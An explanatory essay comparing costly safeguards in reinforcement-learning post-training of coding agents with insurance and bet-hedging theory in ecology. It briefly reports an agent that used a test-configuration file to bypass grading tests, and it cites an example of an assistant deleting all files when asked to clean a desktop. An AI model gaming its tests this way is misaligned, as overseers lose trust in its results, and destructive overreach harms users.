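# When training favors costly safeguards: insurance, bet-hedging and AI post-training

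## Costly safeguards and how training comes to reward them

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading files, editing them and running commands. Suppose an agent has just finished an edit. It can submit the change at once or first run a two-minute test. The test usually passes, so the extra time is usually wasted, but occasionally the test catches something the edit has broken elsewhere in the project.

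Running the test is a safeguard, meaning any behavior that requires giving something up every time and helps only if something would otherwise have gone wrong. The premium is what the agent gives up when nothing goes wrong. In this case, it is two minutes and the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) used to handle the test's output. The hazard is the condition that makes what the agent does without the safeguard fail, which here is a fault in the edit that the agent has not noticed.

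Whether a safeguard is worth using depends heavily on how common the hazard is. Suppose one edit in twenty hides a fault, each undetected fault wastes an hour of the user's time, and a two-minute test catches every fault. Submitting edits untested then wastes an average of three minutes per edit, so the test is worth running. If only one edit in forty hides a fault, the average loss is a minute and a half, and the test takes more time than it saves.

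Many other language model behaviors have this structure. A model that has solved an equation can check its work by substituting the answer back in, which wastes tokens if the answer was already right. A model can show caution by saying "I don't know" to an obscure factual question, where the premium is the lost chance of a correct guess. An agent adds redundancy when it runs a second test after the first has passed, or copies a database before changing it. Deference means handing a decision to a person. In its published specification for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It recommends asking clarifying questions when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants. The premium in this case is the user's time, and most users who make such a request probably resent the question.

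Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, measured how much longer coding agents take when they test more than a task calls for. They paired successful runs of the same agent on the same task, one with only the testing the task called for and one with more. The extra testing made a small four-billion-parameter model take a median of 1.5 times as long when the instructions left the amount of testing open. For four leading models the figure was 1.46. In the paper's central case, the requested test has already passed, so running it again adds time but almost no protection. An agent that has tested nothing yet has more reason to run a test, because its edit may still be faulty.

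### From text predictor to agent

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The resulting "base" model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training uses examples, preferences and rewards to turn it into an assistant or agent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model with a post-trained one. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied the name and then continued with senators, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had been post-trained, answered in two sentences and stopped.

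Lambert divides post-training into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers. In preference fine-tuning, developers collect judgments about which answers people prefer and train the model to give answers like those. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check. Each method can teach the model a safeguard, but for a different reason. Through imitation, the model copies a checking step because the example contained one, whether or not the step ever caught an error. Preference training favors a cautious answer if raters like the way it reads. Verifiable rewards reinforce a safeguard when the task's result is correct.

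The reward stage has also grown quickly. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the model that popularized the method, took about 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Lambert reports that by 2026 a single experimental run to study how the method scales could use 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Some developers now train several specialist models this way and merge them into one. NVIDIA used more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

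*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes reward training as a repeated loop of four steps: take some prompts, have the model generate a set of responses, have something outside the model label the responses good or bad, and adjust the model based on the result. A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a training task. It may be a page of reasoning and an answer for a mathematics question, or dozens of commands for a coding agent. The grader is whatever scores the rollout. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists the usual kinds: a program that compares the answer with a known one, unit tests that run the generated code, a format check, and a second language model that acts as judge where no reference answer exists. The pass rate, p, is the probability that a rollout on a given prompt is graded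 correct.

The loop needs more infrastructure for a coding agent. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Amazon, where 122 training runs used 3.1 million sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) in two weeks. A rollout there goes as follows.

1. The agent receives an issue to fix and a sandbox holding the project, and it runs commands and edits files until it stops.
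2. The trainer extracts a patch, meaning the agent's changes to the code. It leaves out test-configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.
3. The trainer applies the patch in a second, separate sandbox and runs the official tests there.
4. A patch that fails the tests, or that will not apply, scores zero. The score goes to the training algorithm.

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe for software engineering agents. Under it, a patch that passes nine of ten tests scores the same as one that passes none.

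The agent runs its own two-minute test in the first sandbox, and the grader receives only the patch, so the test raises the score only when it leads the agent to repair a fault that the official tests would have exposed. If the official tests miss the fault, the score doesn't reflect the hour the user loses. The two minutes of testing may not affect the score either, unless the developer penalizes time or the run hits a limit. Luo and colleagues found that some of the small model's failures came from runs that repeated the full set of tests until they ran out of time or allowed steps.

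### How a score changes behavior

The simplest algorithm for turning scores into changes in a model is REINFORCE, and its rule (the policy-gradient rule) fits on one line:

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the rollout and r its score. The model's parameters are θ, and πθ(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y given x. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make this rollout more probable, and α is a small positive step size. The baseline b is a reference score, often an average. The update makes a rollout more likely if its advantage, r − b, is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise in the updates, and Lambert notes that it leaves the expected update unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the rollout.

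Algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes it from other attempts at the same task. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO as a cheaper relative of an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second model just to predict scores. GRPO samples a group of rollouts on one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four rollouts of the coding agent, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, might look like this:

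| Rollout | What the agent did | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ran the test, found a fault, repaired it | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| B | Ran the test, which passed | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| C | Submitted untested; the edit was sound | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| D | Submitted untested; the edit was faulty | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Mroueh gives the same advantages as functions of the pass rate p, which is 0.75 here: √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate varies with the size of the group and with how the programmer computes the standard deviation. For example, dividing by three instead of four in the variance would give +0.5 and −1.5. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the relative weight of easy and hard prompts.

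The two rollouts with a test have an average advantage of +0.58, and the two without average −0.58. This group therefore moves the model toward testing, although nothing in the rule refers to tests. But one group is weak evidence that testing helps. Rollout C succeeded by luck, and its advantage reinforces submitting untested as strongly as B's reinforces testing. GRPO in this form also assigns the same advantage to every token of a rollout, so A's success reinforces the test, the repair and any pointless command between them. Over many groups such accidents should roughly cancel, because a pointless command turns up in failures about as often as in successes.

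If all four rollouts pass, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group neither encourages nor discourages testing. With a pass rate of 95 percent and independent rollouts, this happens in about 81 percent of groups of four. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question, which would reduce the figure to about 4 percent. A rare fault is therefore much more likely to affect training when the groups are large.

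The full algorithm also caps how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of a token. It usually penalizes drifting away from a reference copy of the model too, though Lambert reports that many developers now switch this penalty off.

### Two questions about survival

A safeguard that on average prevents more loss of score than it causes would presumably survive training, because the training objective favors a higher average score. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states this objective as expected reward, averaged over prompts and over the model's responses, and identifies REINFORCE as the basis of both PPO and GRPO.

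Even when an objective favors a behavior, training can be slow to reach it, because the updates act only on what the model already samples. Davis and Recht point out that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no refinement of the algorithm will make progress. An agent that never runs a test is in much the same position with respect to testing. Huang and colleagues construct a one-prompt problem in which the base model needs at most six attempts, on average, to produce a best response. They prove that REINFORCE nevertheless drives the probability of the best response to almost nothing while the average reward climbs, and that recovery can take exponentially many steps. This happens even with perfectly accurate gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause. The problem is a worst case built for the proof, and although Huang and colleagues expect the effect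 to persist in real training, the theorem does not establish how often it occurs. An agent could plausibly follow the same path, learning early to submit fast and then testing so seldom that the benefit of testing has little effect on the updates.

It is harder to say whether safeguards survive training when they only reduce variation, and perhaps lower the average a little. Suppose 5 tasks in 100 carry the hazard. An agent that never tests passes all 95 ordinary tasks and fails the other 5. An agent that always tests handles the hazard but runs out of time on 7 percent of tasks of either kind, so it passes 93 percent overall. Expected reward therefore favors the agent that never tests by two points. Someone who expects the hazard to become more common, or who cannot tolerate several failures in a row, might well prefer the agent that tests. Whether anything in post-training also favors that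 agent depends on how scores are combined across rollouts and tasks, which developers do in several ways.

Ecology may offer answers because natural selection presents the same problem. A bird that lifts its head to look for hawks loses feeding time each time and benefits only when a hawk is there. Selection makes such behaviors more or less common according to their payoffs, without foresight, much as reward training does. Ecologists have mathematical models of when such behaviors persist, including models of bet-hedging, in which a strategy spreads despite a lower average payoff because its payoffs vary less over time.

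## Insurance and bet-hedging in ecology

Offspring have offspring of their own, so a lineage grows by multiplication. If it doubles one year and triples the next, it ends up six times as large. If it leaves no survivors in some year, it dies out, however well it did in earlier years. Ecologists use this to explain the spread of safeguards that lower the average number of offspring.

Suppose good and bad years are equally common, and a whole valley shares the same weather. A specialist plant leaves 2.0 descendants in a good year and 0.4 in a bad one, while a cautious plant leaves 1.1 every year. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 1.2 for the specialist and 1.1 for the cautious plant. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n payoffs. It gives the constant yearly factor that would produce the same growth, and for the specialist it is √(2.0 × 0.4), or 0.89. If each type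 starts with 1,000 plants and good and bad years turn up equally often, their numbers develop like this:

| | Specialist | Cautious type |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| Plants after 2 years | 800 | 1,210 |
| Plants after 10 years | 328 | 2,594 |
| Plants after 20 years | 107 | 6,727 |

The final number of plants depends on how many years are good, not on their order. Averaged over every possible 20-year history, the specialist ends with about 38,000 plants, far more than the cautious type, but that average comes mostly from a few very lucky histories. The specialist finishes ahead only if at least 13 of the 20 years are good, and the chance of that is 13 percent.

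A standard approximation shows how variation lowers growth. If μ is the arithmetic mean of the payoffs, σ² their variance and G their geometric mean, then

ln G ≈ ln μ − σ²/(2μ²)

The specialist's variance is 0.64, so the formula gives 0.18 − 0.22 = −0.04, a decline of about 4 percent a year, but the true decline is 11 percent. The estimate is off because the formula assumes small fluctuations, and the specialist's payoffs vary by two-thirds of their mean. The formula is much more accurate when fluctuations are smaller. Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, describes a test of five such approximations on 233 series of stock values. All five came well within 1 percent of the true geometric mean.

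### From insured cargo to dormant seeds

The earliest use of the geometric mean that Stearns found is in Bernoulli's 1738 paper on risk. In Bernoulli's example, Caius, a merchant in St. Petersburg, has goods in Amsterdam that will be worth 10,000 rubles if they arrive. Five ships in a hundred sink on the way, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The expected loss is 500 rubles, so buying insurance lowers Caius's average wealth by 300. Bernoulli compared the geometric means of the possible fortunes and concluded that Caius should still insure if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, but that a richer merchant should decline because he can absorb the loss.

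Behavioral ecologists call a safeguard insurance if it prevents more loss than it causes and so raises the arithmetic mean. They call it bet-hedging if it lowers the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean. By these definitions, Caius's insurance policy is bet-hedging.

Maximizing the geometric mean has a firmer basis in biology than in commerce. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* points out that it is right only for investors whose attitude to risk is to value each doubling of wealth equally. The argument for lineages doesn't depend on an attitude to risk, because their numbers grow by multiplication.

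Cohen brought the idea into ecology in 1966 with a model of annual plants whose seeds do not all germinate in the first year. In a simple version, a fraction g of the seeds germinate and each produces Y new seeds, while the rest stay in the soil and survive with probability s. The number of seeds then changes each year by a growth factor of (1 − g)s + gY. Suppose Y is 4 in good years and 0 in bad years, the two are equally common, and s is 0.9. If all the seeds germinate, the arithmetic mean of the growth factor is 2.0, but the lineage dies out in the first bad year. Germinating about 35 percent of the seeds gives the highest geometric mean, 1.08. A lineage that does this doubles in good years and shrinks to 58 percent of its size in bad ones, so its arithmetic mean is only 1.29.

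Slatkin described such genotypes in 1974 as hedging their bets. At about the same time, Gillespie distinguished two kinds of variation, which Schreiber (2015) compares in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*. If the number of offspring varies only between generations, so that all individuals of a genotype do well or badly together, selection in a very large population favors the genotype with the higher μ − τ²/2, where μ is the mean number of offspring and τ² is the variance between generations. If individuals vary independently within each generation, selection favors the genotype with the higher μ − σ²/N, where σ² is the variance within a generation and N is the population size. Both results assume a mean close to 1. In a population of 1,000, the same amount of variance therefore counts 500 times as much against a genotype when it is between generations as when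 it is within them.

Seger and Brockmann (1987) provided the field's standard example, about wet and dry years. Philippi and Seger wrote in *Hedging one's evolutionary bets, revisited* (1989) that recent studies suggested bet-hedging "may operate in a wide range of plant and animal species."

### Two ways to reduce a lineage's risk

Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, use a version of the wet-and-dry example with four types of annual plant. One type does best in dry years, another does best in wet years, and a generalist does fairly well in both. Each seed of the fourth, diversified type has a 44 percent chance of growing into a dry-year plant and otherwise becomes a wet-year plant. None of the four can adjust its development to the weather. Where a reliable cue exists, biologists expect plasticity instead. The numbers of offspring below are relative to the best possible result,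 and wet and dry years are equally common.

| | Dry-year specialist | Wet-year specialist | Generalist | Diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry year | 1 | 0.6 | 0.785 | 0.776 |
| Wet year | 0.58 | 1 | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.79 | 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
| Geometric mean | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean of the four, yet it displaces both specialists. Biologists call this conservative bet-hedging, in which every individual has low-risk traits. The diversified type displaces the other three, although each of its plants is as exposed to the weather as a specialist. The mixture protects the type because some of its plants suit the conditions every year.

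To explain how two such different strategies can both work, Starrfelt and Kokko split the variance of a genotype's yearly success into two factors. One is σ², the variance in success that a single individual faces. The other is ρ, the correlation in success between two individuals of the same genotype in the same year. The genotype's variance is their product, so

G ≈ μ − ρσ²/(2μ)

All wet-year specialists do well or badly together, so ρ is 1. Their individual variance is 0.04, and the formula gives 0.8 − 0.04/1.6 = 0.775, matching the table. The generalist has no penalty because its σ² is zero. The diversified type has an individual variance of about 0.042, slightly more than the wet-year specialist's, but its correlation is only about 0.01, so the penalty almost disappears. A strategy can also reduce both σ² and ρ, so Starrfelt and Kokko treat conservative and diversified bet-hedging as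 the ends of a continuum.

A safeguard that lowers the arithmetic mean can thus still be beneficial overall if it makes each individual's results steadier or makes relatives fail at different times. If relatives already fail at different times, however, either kind of bet-hedging adds little benefit.

### Shared and individual risk

Whether relatives fail together depends on what ecologists call the grain of the environment. In a coarse-grained environment, all members of a lineage experience the same conditions in a given generation, such as a valley-wide drought. In a fine-grained environment, they experience different conditions at the same time, as when one hollow floods and the next stays dry.

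Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate this with a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or one egg in each of two. Each nest has a 50 percent chance of flooding, which kills everything in it. Either way, an average of one offspring survives. With a single nest she gets none or two, while with two nests she often gets exactly one. If nests flood independently and the population is large, spreading the eggs gives her genotype almost no advantage, because thousands of other mothers with the same genotype are also laying eggs, and the failures and successes average out within the season. If building a second nest even slightly reduced the average number of surviving offspring, selection would eliminate the habit.

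Changing the grain also reverses the result in the valley. Suppose that each year a newly chosen half of the plants of each type has good conditions and the other half has bad ones. The specialist's numbers now grow by a factor of about 1.2 every year. After 20 years its 1,000 plants have become about 38,000, while the cautious type still has 6,727. The payoffs and their frequencies are the same as before, but bad conditions no longer affect all the plants in the same year.

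Many environments lie in between. Starrfelt and Kokko consider years in which either a quarter or three-quarters of the patches are dry. The correlation among specialists falls from 1 to 0.25, and the best proportion of dry-year plants falls from 44 percent to about 30 percent. Some diversification is still beneficial, but the best mixture contains more of the wet-year plant, which has the higher arithmetic mean fitness. These results assume that all the offspring compete in one pool. If they compete within their own patch first, two types can coexist indefinitely.

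Economists have reached a parallel conclusion about choice under risk. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, imagine animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. The chance of sun is 75 percent. In sunny weather a valley nest produces three offspring and a plateau nest none, and in rain the results are reversed. An individual does best by always choosing the valley. Brennan and Lo simulated five types that differed only in their probability of choosing the valley, starting with ten individuals of each, and gave everyone in a generation the same weather. Three of the types fared as follows:

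| Generation | Valley 50% of the time | Valley 75% of the time | Always valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 13 | 462 | 31,149 | 15,943,230 |
| 14 | 768 | 69,954 | 0 |
| 25 | 61,131 | 173,996,290 | 0 |

The type that always chose the valley was more than 500 times as numerous as its nearest rival in the table until the first rain wiped it out. In the long run, the type that chose the valley 75 percent of the time grew fastest. Psychologists call this pattern probability matching, and it looks irrational in an individual. When Brennan and Lo instead gave each individual independent weather, the type that always chose the valley grew fastest, averaging 2.25 offspring against 1.875 for the type that matched probabilities. The exact match depends on this example's payoffs, but some degree of randomizing can grow fastest whenever the risk is shared and neither choice is clearly better.

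Schreiber joined the two extremes in one formula. A genotype's long-term success is approximately

r = μ − ρσ²/2 − (1 − ρ)σ²/N

where σ² is now the variance across all individuals and years. With ρ at 1 or 0, the formula reduces to Gillespie's results for shared and independent variation. Schreiber applied it to another wet-and-dry example, in which the wet-year specialist has a mean of 0.8 and the diversified type 0.794. In a population of 500, the diversified type wins only if the correlation between the conditions that two individuals meet is above about 0.4. Smaller populations require a higher correlation.

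*Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal* reports simulations in which variation across space and variation over time selected for similar amounts of random difference between individuals, contrary to Starrfelt and Kokko. Together, the two kinds of variation could select for much more of this difference than either did alone. These results suggest that the sharp contrast between coarse and fine grain in Starrfelt and Kokko's simpler model may not hold for every organism. They do not refute that model under its own assumptions, because the simulations followed a continuously varying trait and also varied dispersal and life history.

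Risk can also average out within a single life. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) models animals that choose between a safe food patch worth 1.8 and a variable one worth 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability. The variable patch has the higher arithmetic mean, 2.0, but a geometric mean of only 0.87. If all the animals share the same luck and each makes one choice before reproducing, the safe patch is much better. If each makes several choices and adds up the food, good and bad results partly cancel before they affect reproduction. The two patches are about equally good with five choices, and the variable patch is better with more than five. Fewer choices are needed when the animals' luck is less alike.

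### When playing safe also raises the average

Many cautious behaviors can be explained without the geometric mean. A small bird in winter has to put on enough fat during the day to stay warm through the night, but extra fat makes it slower to escape a hawk. Suppose a lean bird has a 1 percent chance each day of being caught and dies if the night is unusually cold, while a fatter bird has a 2 percent chance of being caught but survives the cold. If one night in 20 is that cold, the lean bird's chance of surviving the day and night is 94 percent and the fatter bird's is 98 percent. The extra fat is insurance because it raises average survival.

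If only one night in 200 is that cold, the lean bird is more likely to survive, at 98.5 percent against 98. Selection in a large population favors leanness when cold strikes birds independently, because some have found better shelter than others. But if the same cold night strikes every bird, it kills the whole lean lineage. The extra fat is then bet-hedging, because the fatter lineage outlasts the lean one despite its lower average survival.

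The coding agents described earlier differ in the same way. The two-minute test is insurance if faults are common enough that running it saves time on average. If constant testing lowers an agent's overall pass rate, only something like bet-hedging could favor it.

Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, asked how much caution insurance and bet-hedging each explain. They started from a lopsided fitness curve, in which success falls steeply on one side of the best trait value, as it does for a bird with too little fat, and gently on the other. If conditions vary, the best strategy is to aim some distance from the peak, on the gentle side, so that an error does not cause a steep loss of fitness. This shift counts as insurance because it raises arithmetic mean fitness.

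They then let the curve move randomly between generations and calculated two optima, one for the arithmetic mean and one for the geometric mean. Any shift in the geometric optimum beyond the arithmetic one is conservative bet-hedging. With fluctuations half as large as the curve's width, insurance put the arithmetic optimum 0.60 units from the peak, and the geometric optimum was 0.77 units away, so bet-hedging added 27 percent. With fluctuations three times the width, the distances were 0.771 and 0.783, and bet-hedging added only 1.6 percent.

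Hedging adds less when conditions fluctuate more, because the model also allows a lineage to diversify. Under large fluctuations, the best lineages produce very varied individuals. Averaging over these individuals makes the lineage's own fitness curve less lopsided, so a further shift toward safety brings less benefit. When Haaland and colleagues held the variation among individuals at a low level, the extra shift was larger. The range of 1.6 to 27 percent therefore applies to organisms that are free to diversify and is not a general upper limit on bet-hedging.

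A model of great tits supports the same conclusion. The birds need their chicks to hatch near the peak in the food supply, and an error in one direction does much more harm than an error in the other. Lof and colleagues, whose work Haaland and colleagues discuss, found that maximizing expected success is enough to make the birds miss the peak on the safer side. Variation in success was often close to its lowest at the same laying dates, so bet-hedging could reduce it little further.

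Observers can easily mistake insurance for bet-hedging because both look like caution. Byrne and Keogh found that female frogs that spawned in several nests had more surviving offspring on average than those that used only one. Starrfelt and Kokko point out that a higher average is enough to explain such behavior, though people often describe it as spreading risk.

### Evidence from deserts and laboratories

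Bet-hedging is hard to demonstrate because a researcher has to show that the strategy both lowers arithmetic mean fitness and raises geometric mean fitness under the conditions in which it evolved. *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* lists further criteria for microbes. The varied individuals must be genetically identical, their lineages must be able to switch back and forth between states, and the environment must change so unpredictably that sensing and responding to the changes would lower fitness overall.

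Delayed germination, the case Cohen modeled, is still the strongest field example of bet-hedging. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* calls it the classic example and describes it as clearly demonstrated in that desert's annual plants. Gremer and Venable fitted a mathematical model of germination and seed survival to field observations of desert annuals. The theory predicts more dormancy where growing is riskier, and they found that species whose success after germination fluctuated more kept a larger proportion of their seeds in the soil.

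But a comparison between species cannot show which trait evolved first. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection* models a fixed seed bank and lets the growing plants evolve. A large store of dormant seeds protects a lineage from disasters above ground, so selection can favor mutants whose success fluctuates more widely. This would produce the same correlation between dormancy and fluctuation even if dormancy had not evolved as a hedge.

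Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers control the environment and can watch the strategy appear. Beaumont and colleagues did this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* describes their procedure:

1. They started 12 separate lines from an ancestor that forms smooth colonies and grew each one for three days in an unshaken broth.
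2. They spread the cells on plates and discarded every colony that looked like the ancestor.
3. From the most common new type in each line, they picked one colony at random and used it to start the next culture, this time in a shaken broth.
4. After three more days they again discarded the founding type and chose a new one. They then repeated the cycle, alternating between the two broths.

By the ninth round, only 2 of the 12 lines had produced bacteria that switched at random between two forms, with the same genotype producing both opaque and translucent colonies. Under these rules, a lineage that produces only its founding type dies out, so its geometric mean fitness is zero. Random switching provides a new type every round without waiting for a mutation. The experiment shows that such a strategy can evolve from scratch under extreme, shared fluctuations, but not how often natural conditions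 are extreme enough.

Bacteria outside such experiments also produce varied forms. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes "persister" cells in *E. coli*, which do not grow and can survive an antibiotic that kills their genetically identical neighbors. They make up about one in a million cells in a fast-growing population, so the population gives up very little growth for insurance that can save the whole lineage.

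Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. The title of Simons's 2011 review refers to "the elusive empirical evidence for bet-hedging," and Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, still described actual cases in the wild as elusive. A mixture of forms in a population may come from random variation among genetically identical individuals or from genetic differences that suit individuals to different conditions. Even genetically identical cells can diversify in a stable environment as a form of specialization unrelated to risk.

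Results from animal studies vary. In *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that individual fruit flies differ strikingly in the light and temperature they prefer. They used real weather data to model how these preferences affect survival and reproduction, and concluded that bet-hedging may explain the differences. This conclusion depends on the model, since they did not observe fly lineages competing over many years. A study of annual killifishes reports a negative result in its title, *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability*.

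### Small populations and short horizons

The geometric mean describes growth over many generations, so the type with the higher geometric mean can take a long time to pull ahead. In the valley example, the specialist has an even chance of being ahead after one year, a 13 percent chance after 20 years and a 0.6 percent chance after 100. But the gap between the two geometric means is unusually wide in that example. Stearns notes that when bad years are rare and the differences are small, a risk-prone type can outcompete a cautious one for hundreds or even thousands of generations.

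Small populations cause a separate problem for the geometric-mean rule, which comes from models with infinite populations, as Proulx and Day (2001) point out in *What can Invasion Analyses Tell us about Evolution under Stochasticity*. In a finite population, chance can eliminate a type with the better long-run prospects before those prospects matter. Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024), in *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, examined the classical claim that a bet-hedger evolves if and only if it has the higher geometric mean. According to Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, the results of Weissman et al. show that this prediction can reverse in populations of around 100 when the geometric means differ by about 0.01. The number of competing types may matter as well, since increasing it favored riskier choices in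 the finite-population simulations of *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*.

Okabe and colleagues also ran a million simulations of an example from Philippi and Seger, in which good and bad years are equally common. Each year, a bad-year specialist's population is multiplied by 0.6 or 1.0, and a diversified type's by 0.8 or 0.79. The diversified type has the higher geometric mean, and its populations were more likely to survive for about the first 30 generations. After about 40 generations, the specialist's were more likely to survive, although the differences were by then extremely small. Every lineage in this example shrinks on average, so a steady one declines toward extinction, while a variable one is occasionally kept going by a run of favorable years.

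This reversal concerns how long an isolated population survives, whereas the classical argument for bet-hedging concerns which of several competing types takes over. Okabe and colleagues left competition out of their models. They also treated the payoffs as literal growth rates. In Starrfelt and Kokko's similar example the payoffs are relative, so 0.58 can stand for 58 seeds per plant, and a lineage with that payoff need not be shrinking.

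Tal and Tran included competition and reached a result more favorable to the classical rule. They modeled two lineages in the same fluctuating environment. A lineage wins if it outgrows the other within a fixed number of generations without first falling below an extinction threshold. The best reply to a particular opponent sometimes differed from the strategy with the highest geometric mean. But when both lineages could use any strategy, the geometric-mean strategy was the only one where neither could do better by switching once both had adopted it. This held for every time horizon they considered, as long as the risk of extinction was low.

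## Does reward training penalize variation as natural selection does?

For post-training to favor bet-hedging the way natural selection does, it would have to resemble selection in four respects:

1. Several behaviors compete inside one model, as types of plant compete in a valley.
2. A behavior that succeeds becomes more common.
3. Each round multiplies a behavior's share in proportion to its payoff, so gains and losses compound.
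4. A hazard strikes many rollouts of the same behavior in the same round.

Ordinary reward training does not generally favor steady results, because it does not multiply each behavior's share in proportion to its payoff. This is true even though behaviors compete inside models, successful ones spread, and hazards sometimes affect many rollouts at once. Some other parts of model development do multiply shares this way, so the geometric mean of payoffs matters there, as it does in natural selection.

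### Competing behaviors inside one model

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 1,500 transcripts of multiple-choice questions, each labeled A or B. In the transcripts, a character called Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, while a character called Bob did the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. The researchers then rewarded correct answers, using only questions labeled A, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labeled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on the same questions labeled B.

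The result also held with 20 characters that each answered under three of six labels. Training on three labels selected the only character that answered under all three.

Barzdukas and colleagues planted these characters deliberately, so ordinary models may not contain such distinct competing strategies. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, looked for competing strategies in a model without planted characters. They count two rollouts as the same strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond alike to updates from other rollouts. Among a seven-billion-parameter model's correct solutions to mathematics problems, pairs that used the same method reinforced each other much more than pairs that used different methods, which had little effect on each other or suppressed each other. Testing work and submitting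 it untested could plausibly compete in the same way, though this experiment covered only mathematical methods.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived equations for how such shares change under GRPO. They sort a model's possible answers to a prompt into a few recurring "reasoning modes" and find that modes with above-average scores grow while the others shrink. This resembles the replicator equation, the standard model of selection among competing types:

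rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a type's share, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ the average fitness of the population.

In training, fitness depends on the grader, and graders make mistakes. The equations predict that accuracy rises if the grader is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, and falls if the reverse is true. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding errors to the grading of Python tasks. Accuracy switched from rising to falling at about the predicted point.

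### Why the two processes favor different averages

Suppose two types have shares x₁ and x₂ and payoffs W₁ and W₂ in a given year. Selection multiplies each type's numbers by its payoff, so

change in ln(x₁/x₂) = ln W₁ − ln W₂

Over many years, these changes add up to the number of years times the difference between the two types' average log payoffs. A type's average log payoff is the logarithm of its geometric mean payoff, so the type with the higher geometric mean comes to outnumber the other.

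The version of reward training closest to this is the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's behavior rather than its parameters. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes it as a multiplicative-weights update, which multiplies the probability of each action by the exponential of its value. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects the same update to a standard discrete form of the replicator equation. With step size α and rewards r₁ and r₂, the result is

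change in ln(x₁/x₂) = α(r₁ − r₂)

These changes add up to α times the number of rounds times the difference in average reward. The arithmetic mean therefore decides.

The valley example shows how much this matters. The specialist's payoff is 2.0 in good rounds and 0.4 in bad ones, while the cautious type always gets 1.1. Suppose both start with half the total, good and bad rounds are equally common, and α is 0.1. If the payoffs act as numbers of offspring in one case and as rewards in the other, the specialist fares as follows:

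| | Natural selection | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log ratio, good round | +0.60 | +0.09 |
| Change in log ratio, bad round | −1.01 | −0.07 |
| Average change per round | −0.21 | +0.01 |
| Specialist's share after 20 rounds | 1.6% | 55% |
| Specialist's share after 200 rounds | almost 0% | 88% |

The difference is greatest when a payoff is zero. A zero payoff wipes out a plant type at once, but a behavior that earns no reward in one round of training loses only a little of its share to its rivals and can regain it in the next good round.

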